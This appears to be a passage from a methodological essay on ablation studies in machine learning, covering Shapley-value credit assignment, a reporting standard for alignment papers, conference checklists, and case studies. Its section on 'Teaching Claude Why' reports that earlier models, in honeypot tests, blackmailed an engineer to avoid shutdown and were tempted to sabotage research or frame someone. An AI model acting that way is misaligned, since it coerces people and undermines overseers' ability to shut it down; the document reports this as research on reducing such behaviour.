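In the *ablation game*, v(S) is the score when the settings in S have their tuned values and all others keep their defaults. This game has the same two endpoints as Fawcett and Hoos's path but covers every combination between them. In the *tunability game*, v(S) is the best score that any values of the settings in S can reach while the others keep their defaults. This is similar to the tuned score w(S), but in w(S), S is a set of components. The idea for the tunability game comes from *Tunability* (Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl, 2018), which measured how much an algorithm gains from tuning one setting, or a pair, and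 leaving the rest at their defaults.

To see the difference, suppose the default score is 60, tuning either the learning rate or the momentum alone can raise it to 68, and tuning both can raise it to 70. A search returns a configuration that changes only the learning rate and scores 68. The ablation game gives the learning rate 8 points and the momentum none, because the momentum didn't change. The tunability game gives each 5 points.

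Wever and colleagues found this pattern in a Transformer language model. In the ablation game, the initial learning rate received most of the credit for a tuned configuration. In the tunability game, the learning rate and the momentum received equal credit, with a negative interaction between them. The search had tuned the learning rate, but tuning the momentum instead would have brought a similar improvement. Someone who read only the ablation result might conclude that momentum doesn't matter.

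They also report that interactions among at most three settings explain most of the improvement, although larger interactions exist. A model limited to these low-order terms matched the full set of scores almost perfectly. This match is stronger evidence when there are more settings. With five settings, the model includes 25 of the 31 possible terms, so a close fit is expected. With ten, it includes only 175 of 1,023. Wever and colleagues left the claim out of the abstract when they published the paper in 2026. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use fractional designs or reversed orders, but it concerns settings, and components may interact differently.

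### What an average can hide

A Shapley value or main effect includes combinations that nobody would deploy. In Liu's experiment, half of the combinations lacked tools and scored 0.043 on average, but they still count toward the value of every other component. Reflection has a Shapley value of +0.004 on the fact-combining questions, so it looks harmless. Liu also ran 11 of the combinations that include tools with ten seeds each, and five pairs of these differ only in reflection:

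| Already present, besides tools | Change when reflection is added |
|---|---|
| nothing | −0.040 |
| memory | −0.034 |
| planning, reasoning | −0.011 |
| planning, reasoning, memory | −0.004 |
| reasoning | +0.005 |

A developer would include tools in any serious system, so these five differences are more useful than the average over all 32 combinations. They suggest leaving reflection out for this model and task. This may not hold for larger models, since adding reflection to tools raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model by 0.072 in a single run. A team can exclude combinations that lack an indispensable component by making that component part of the baseline and averaging only over the others, which would take 16 configurations here.

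Fawcett and Hoos likewise object that a measure averaged over all of a program's possible settings may not apply to any particular configuration that performs well. They therefore measure only between two configurations that matter to the user.

The choice of baseline also changes the result. In *HyperSHAP*, Wever and colleagues give an example with two settings that each add 1 point when they have the right value. The tunability game gives each setting 1 point if both defaults are wrong, but zero if both are already right. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests language models in the four modules of an agent, using all 16 combinations. When a module is "absent", an 8-billion-parameter Llama model runs it instead of the model under test. A value near zero therefore means the two models do that job about equally well, and the module itself may still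 be essential.

Credit also depends on how the team divides the method into components. If a gain of 10 points requires both A and B, each has a Shapley value of 5. If the team splits B into two components, both necessary, A's value falls to 3.3, although the system is the same.

Noise harms interaction estimates most. In Liu's first run, the interaction between step-by-step reasoning and reflection was +0.126 when tools were present, but the average over ten seeds was +0.045. Liu also reports a three-way synergy of 0.175 among tools, reasoning and reflection, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and treats it as exploratory. A three-way interaction combines eight scores, so its standard error is 2.8 times that of a single score. Running every combination gives an estimate of every interaction, but with one seed per combination, many of them will be too imprecise to use.

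### Matching the measure to the question

The table gives the number of configurations for five components, before repeating any of them with other seeds.

| Question | Measure | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Which one component should we add to the baseline? | Add-one-in | 6 |
| Which one component can we remove from the full system? | Leave-one-out | 6 |
| How much does a component help across many different systems? | Main effect | 32, or 16 in a half fraction |
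| Which pairs are redundant or synergistic? | Pairwise interactions | 32, or 16 in a half fraction |
| How should we divide the total gain among the components? | Shapley value | 32, or 10 with one order and its reverse |
| Which few changes produce most of the gain? | Ablation path | 16 in one direction |
| Which settings are worth tuning? | Shapley value in the tunability game | 32, each with its own search |

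The half fraction and the pair of opposite orders both assume that interactions among three or more components are negligible. For five components, a half fraction and a greedy path take the same number of runs. The half fraction measures every main effect and every pairwise interaction, while the path gives only one order and can miss components that work only together. The path is still useful to a team that wants a smaller system, because the team has run the system at each step and could deploy any of them.

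## What a paper on an alignment method should report

Researchers who propose an alignment method (a way to make an AI system behave as its developers intend) can make weak or strong claims about it. Stronger claims need more experiments, so a team can save computing power by deciding early which claim to make.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The whole recipe works | The baseline and the full system, equally well tuned, compared on new runs and new test data |
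| This component is necessary | In addition, the full system without the component, retuned |
| This component is the cause of the gain | In addition, the component alone, and a control that lacks only its supposed active ingredient |
| It will help your system | The same results on several models and recipes, including one that resembles yours |

The claim that a whole recipe works needs no ablation, because a reader can adopt the recipe as it stands.

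Removing a component shows at most that the tested recipe needs it. Another recipe might do as well without it, just as the single-stage JustRL recipe beat a nine-stage recipe that started from the same model. A paper should therefore describe a component as "necessary in this recipe", not just "necessary".

A team has to test a component both with and without the rest of the recipe before calling it the cause of a gain. Suppose the full recipe gains 10 points. If the component alone gains 9 and the others alone gain 2, the component adds 9 points when it comes first and 8 when it comes last, so it accounts for most of the gain in either position. If the component alone gains 1 and the others alone gain 1, most of the gain comes from combining them, and neither is the cause on its own.

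Researchers usually also explain why a component works, and they should test that explanation with a separate control. Suppose a team trains a model on stories about honest AI systems, and the model then lies less often. Any extra text might have had this effect, so the team should also train a model on the same amount of ordinary fiction.

Results from one model can't show that a component will help a different system. For example, the performance guidance for programming agents helped GPT-5 but added nothing to GPT-5.2 once it had the special programming language.

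### A reporting standard

The following eight items would let a reader check most claims about components.

1. List the components in the order the team tried them, including the ones it dropped. The list shows what was already in place at each test and how many chances luck had. If a team tests 20 useless components independently at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A dropped component may also deserve a second test, like the data filter that lowered a model's score until its developers added reinforcement learning.
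2. Give the number of configurations and the compute spent on each variant, including the baseline. Without these figures, a reader can't tell a better method from a longer search.
3. State which variants the team retuned, and over what ranges. Removing a component at the full system's settings tends to exaggerate its value, and adding it at the baseline's settings tends to hide it.
4. Report add-one-in and leave-one-out results together. The gap between them reveals redundancy or synergy.
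5. Remove pairs of components that may overlap. Suppose two sets of training examples teach a model to refuse the same kinds of harmful request. Removing either set raises the rate of harmful answers by 1 point, but removing both raises it by 15. A leave-one-out table would make both sets look almost useless, and a reader who dropped both would get a much less safe model. Each pair takes one extra configuration.
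6. Repeat the final comparison with new seeds and give confidence intervals. The intervals should reflect the number of training runs, not just the number of test prompts.
7. Keep the data used for choosing a method apart from the data used for reporting its results. A test can be absent from the training data and still guide the choice among many candidates, so the winner's score on it includes some luck.
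8. Score every variant on safety, over-refusal (how often the model refuses harmless requests) and capability.

The intervals in item 6 are easy to get wrong. Testing one trained model on 10,000 prompts measures that model's behavior precisely but provides only one observation of the training method. Krishnamachari uses the term *pseudoreplication* for counting such related measurements as independent. Suppose the rate of harmful answers has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then about ±3.7 points with three runs and ±1.1 points with ten, however many prompts the team uses.

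Item 8 matters because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. In the invented example below, component A is a loss term that discourages harmful answers, and component B is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

| Components | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 3% |
| A | 4% | 25% |
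| B | 21% | 2% |
| A, B | 5% | 6% |

B makes the model 1 point worse on the safety score whether or not A is present, so a team that looked only at safety would drop it. But B also reduces refusals of harmless requests by 19 points when A is present, compared with only 1 point when A is absent. The team would need both scores for all four variants to see this.

Reporting three kinds of score also gives researchers more chances to emphasize whichever looks best. Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting all secondary metrics, whether or not they favor the method. For a safety method, the primary metric could be the rate of harmful answers, with a limit set in advance on how much over-refusal may rise.

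### What conferences already require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers that don't include its checklist. The 2026 checklist has questions about how authors chose their hyperparameters, whether they report error bars, how much compute each run took, and whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and doing so is generally not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS also accepts negative results as a type of contribution, so researchers can submit results on components that failed.

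The other two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, ask for less in their general instructions. ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers reproducibility in deciding which papers to accept, but its 2026 author instructions don't list experimental details to report. ICLR makes a reproducibility statement optional.

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for conferences on language technology, asks more about the search. Its checklist covers the compute used for all experiments, not just the final runs, and the results of hyperparameter searches, including those the team stopped early. Authors must also say whether a score is a maximum, a mean or a single run. In 2021, NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in a search.

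| Item in the proposed standard | NeurIPS checklist | ACL Rolling Review checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Order of trials and dropped components | only whether failed experiments used extra compute | only for hyperparameter searches |
| Search effort for each variant | partly | partly |
| Retuning of ablated variants | no | no |
| Add-one-in and leave-one-out together | no | no |
| Joint removal of overlapping components | no | no |
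| New seeds and intervals | intervals only | intervals only |
| Separate data for selection | asks for data splits | yes, for hyperparameters |
| Safety, over-refusal and capability for every variant | no | no |

Both checklists cover noise and compute fairly well but include no questions about how an ablation is designed. A paper can therefore satisfy either one with a single table that adds components cumulatively, without retuning the settings at each step. Krishnamachari's ten-point minimum for a defensible evaluation adds strong baselines, paired comparisons and evidence of where a method doesn't help. It doesn't mention ablations either, although the guide discusses them elsewhere.

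### Advice, documents and stories

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced a serious failure in its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, earlier models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. These scenarios, called *honeypots*, give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The other honeypots in the study tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

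Three of the remedies were new kinds of training text:

- Advice data are conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.
- Constitution documents discuss Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Most of them imitate ordinary text such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
- Stories are fiction about AI systems that behave well.

Three components have seven combinations besides the baseline. The table shows what Kutasov and colleagues report for each.

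| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Advice | misbehavior fell from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three honeypots |
| Stories | a significant drop with 14 million tokens |
| Documents | less blackmail, and the reference point for adding stories |
| Documents and stories | blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Advice and documents | no direct test, but two models had documents followed by other high-quality conversations |
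| Advice and stories | no result |
| All three | no result that separates the parts |

We can't use these percentages to rank the components, because the starting models and the tests differed. Kutasov and colleagues added the advice data to Claude Sonnet 4, a finished model, and averaged the results over three honeypots. They gave the documents and stories to base models, which then had a short period of conversation training, and the 65% and 19% are for blackmail alone. Claude Sonnet 4 already misbehaved less on its tests before it was given the advice data, which could partly explain why advice looks far more effective in the table.

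The result for advice is impressive because the conversations don't resemble the honeypots. In the advice data, the model only talks to a user who has a dilemma, whereas in the honeypots it faces the dilemma itself and can act. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on invented honeypots and found that 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots.

That comparison changes two things at once. In both data sets, a model wrote the answers after being given extra instructions to behave well. Claude then rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the constitution better, but the researchers don't describe doing this for the honeypot data.

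| Training data | Extra instructions only | Extra instructions and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 30 million tokens | 3% | no result |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | 19% | 1% |

Without rewriting, the advice data left misbehavior at 19%, barely below the original 22%. So the rewriting may explain much of the 28-fold difference, and rewritten honeypot answers might also work with far less text. Testing this would take one more data set and one short training run.

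In a leave-one-out comparison, Kutasov and colleagues credit the rewriting step with a 19-fold reduction, from 19% to 1%. This ratio is uncertain because the final rate is so close to zero. Leaving out a different step, which improved the users' questions, gave 2%, which they consider within the margin of error of 1%. If the true final rate were 2%, the reduction would be 9.5-fold. The drop of about 18 percentage points is much more certain.

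The researchers tested stories both with and without the documents, so the evidence on stories is better in that respect. Adding about 30 million tokens of stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But the two tests used different stories, so we can't tell from the results whether the benefits of stories and documents overlap. Larger sets of documents also reduced blackmail, so some of the stories' benefit may come from the extra text. A control that adds 30 million tokens of documents instead of stories would test this. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would work as well.

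### Do the improvements stack?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the improvements from documents, high-quality conversations and varied reinforcement learning "stack on top of each other". They tested part of this claim by preparing four versions of a smaller model and then giving each the same reinforcement learning:

1. ordinary conversations only
2. documents, then ordinary conversations
3. documents, then high-quality conversations about avoiding harm
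4. documents, then high-quality conversations about the model's values

None of the four versions has high-quality conversations without documents. The experiment adds components cumulatively in one order, so it measures what documents add to a model with ordinary conversations, and what high-quality conversations add to a model with documents. If high-quality conversations teach most of what the documents teach, the documents might add little to a model that already has those conversations. A fifth version, with high-quality conversations but no documents, would test this.

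They also report that the benefit of the documents survives reinforcement learning and "interacts positively" with it. These are separate findings, because a positive interaction requires the gap between models trained with and without the documents to grow during reinforcement learning.

The study chose its tests better than most because it included a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. The advice-trained model had the best overall score on it, ahead of the models trained on honeypots. The broader assessment matters because training on honeypots can lower honeypot scores without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

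The honeypot scores are not entirely independent of the search, because Kutasov and colleagues used them to compare many data sets, including eight versions of the extra instructions, and highlight the best. A fall from 22% to 1% is too large to be luck, but small differences among the best data sets may be due to chance. The published scores for these variants measure misbehavior and knowledge of the constitution. An agent that refused most tasks would rarely blackmail anyone, so scores for over-refusal and capability would make the comparison more convincing.

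There is good evidence that advice, documents and stories each help a model that lacks the other two, but the claim that a model needs all three remains untested. The missing tests would require little extra training because the advice set is small. A team could prepare four models, one trained on neither documents nor stories, one on documents only, one on stories only, and one on both, and then train a copy of each on the advice data. The four copies would train on 12 million tokens of advice in total, while the largest set of documents had more than 300 million. Putting every model through reinforcement learning as well would take considerably more computation.

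### An ablation table with two readings

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) presents a more conventional ablation. The method adds a penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO) for "risky" tokens in the rejected answer. A token is risky if the model gives it an unusually high probability compared with the reference model. The weight of the penalty grows during training, which Ji and Wan call a curriculum.

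| Variant | Math accuracy | Below full method | Safety accuracy | Below full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.7 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Without reference penalty | 77.5 | 3.2 | 70.2 | 2.9 |
| Without curriculum | 76.3 | 4.4 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Without token-level scoring | 75.1 | 5.6 | 66.5 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.4 | 8.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 |

If each row lacks one component, this is a leave-one-out table. The three losses then sum to 13.2 points in math and 14.2 in safety, well above the total gain of 8.3, so the components are synergistic on balance. Some synergy is unavoidable because the curriculum sets the weight of the token penalty and has no effect without token-level scoring. Removing the scoring therefore removes the benefit of both.

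But Ji and Wan describe the ablation as "gradually removing or replacing key modules", which could mean that each row also lacks the components removed in the rows above it. On math, the reference penalty would then account for 3.2 points, the curriculum for 1.2 and the scoring for 1.2, with 2.7 left over. Token-level scoring is the most important component in the first reading and ties for the least important in the second. The row labels favor the first reading, but one sentence about the design would have made clear which is correct.

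The row without token-level scoring is puzzling. The added penalty consists entirely of token scores, so removing them should leave ordinary DPO, yet this variant beats ordinary DPO by 2.7 points in math and 1.7 in safety. Perhaps Ji and Wan replaced the scores with a penalty on the whole answer, in which case the row measures the effect of substituting one penalty for another. Otherwise, the difference comes from noise or an unreported change in training, and the 2.7 points are almost as large as the 3.2 points credited to the reference penalty.

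Removing the curriculum also requires choosing a constant penalty weight to replace the schedule, which raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 in the full method. The paper doesn't report this constant or whether the researchers tuned it. A badly chosen constant could account for much of the 4.4-point loss.

Ji and Wan averaged three runs but gave no intervals in the ablation table. They ran the math ablation on a "representative" subset of the questions. Ordinary DPO scores 72.4% on this subset and 58.3% on the full test, so the subset is clearly easier, and the drops in score may differ in size or ranking on the full test. They also report no over-refusal score, so a reader can't tell whether any of the safety gain comes from refusing more often.

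The table supports the claim that the full method beats ordinary DPO in these experiments, but it gives little evidence about how to divide the gain among the components. *Teaching Claude Why* has no single table like this one, but its experiments provide more evidence about each component because they include additions, removals and a broader test of behavior.

### When the full design costs too much

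Many teams can't afford to train eight or more versions of a large model several times each. The easiest way for them to meet the standard is to make a weaker claim. A team that has compared only the full system with the baseline can say that the recipe works, but that the team doesn't know which parts matter. This is more useful to readers than an ablation table that only seems to identify those parts.

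A team that wants to make claims about components can do most of the work on a small model. Suppose a method has three components and a run of the large model costs 20 times as much as a run of the small one. Testing all eight combinations on the large model with five seeds takes 40 large runs. A cheaper plan has two parts:

- Test all eight combinations on the small model with five seeds. These 40 runs cost as much as 2 large ones.
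- On the large model, test the baseline, the full system and the full system without the component that matters most to the paper's claims, with three seeds each. This takes 9 runs.

The plan uses as much compute as 11 large runs, just over a quarter of what the full design needs, though tuning would add to both totals. For methods with more components, testing a half fraction of the combinations, or adding components in one order and its reverse, would keep the compute for the small-scale part manageable.

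The main danger is that small-scale results won't hold at larger scale. ScaleRL's precision fix seemed unnecessary on an 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger one, and the ranking of DPO and its rivals on math problems almost reversed between two model sizes. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models. They saw improvements after applying their methods to later production models, but those models also included many other changes. They acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

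A small model may be unable to show the failure that an alignment method is supposed to prevent. For example, a model that can't follow a long email thread won't find the compromising information it would need for blackmail. Its blackmail rate would be close to zero even without the method, so every component would look useless. Before running any ablation, a team should check that the small model misbehaves often enough for an improvement to be visible.

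If a component's effect shrinks or changes sign between the two small sizes, the team has no basis for assuming it will hold at a third. Agreement between the two sizes is weaker evidence, since the effect may still change at another size. The large-model ablation tests only one component, so the paper should label the results for the others as small-scale.

Limited compute is a poor reason to leave out the rest of the standard. Listing dropped components, the number of trials and the settings of each variant requires good records but no extra training. Scoring saved models for over-refusal requires only more test runs.

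### Ablations planned by language models

Language models could reduce the work of designing ablations, but in the published tests they are less reliable than researchers. *AblationBench* tests them on two tasks. In one, a model reads a paper through the method section and proposes five ablations, which an automated judge compares with those the researchers ran. In the other, it reads a full submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the judge compares with the reviewers' requests. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average across both tasks. Its F1 score, which also penalizes proposals that match no target, was 0.35.

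Ten doctoral students scored 0.66 on the first task, against 0.43 for GPT-5.4, mainly because more of their proposals matched the original ablations. Each student planned ablations for only one paper, so the exact gap is uncertain. Some of the models' unmatched proposals may have been good. In a check of 105 proposals by GPT-5.4, 58 matched the original ablations and another 7 were valuable additions.

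Models were better at proposing to remove a component than to modify or replace one. When they proposed modifications, they often suggested varying a hyperparameter instead of replacing a core component with a sensible alternative. This is a significant weakness because 59% of the original ablations were modifications.

*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set an easier task. It gave each model the component to study and a summary of a paper's background, method and main results. Experts rated the proposed design from 1 to 5 for importance, soundness and consistency with the paper. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, while designs by human experts averaged 4.80. The largest gap was in consistency with the paper, where the model scored 4.00 and the human experts scored 4.93.

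An automated judge did not detect this gap, scoring DeepSeek's designs 4.85 for consistency and the human experts' designs 4.84. A team that uses one language model to plan its ablations and another to approve them could therefore accept designs that an expert would reject.

Both benchmarks tested models weaker than the best available in late 2026, so their scores probably understate what models can do now. They also don't assess most of what makes an ablation trustworthy. *AblationBench* counts a proposal as correct if it targets the same part of the method and makes a similar change. A plan to remove each component once, without retuning the rest or testing any pair together, could therefore earn full marks.

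Hugging Face's community project *Reproducing ICML 2026* uses coding agents to try to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that conference. Such agents could also run combinations of components that a paper left out, provided the code is public and the paper lists the components that were tried.
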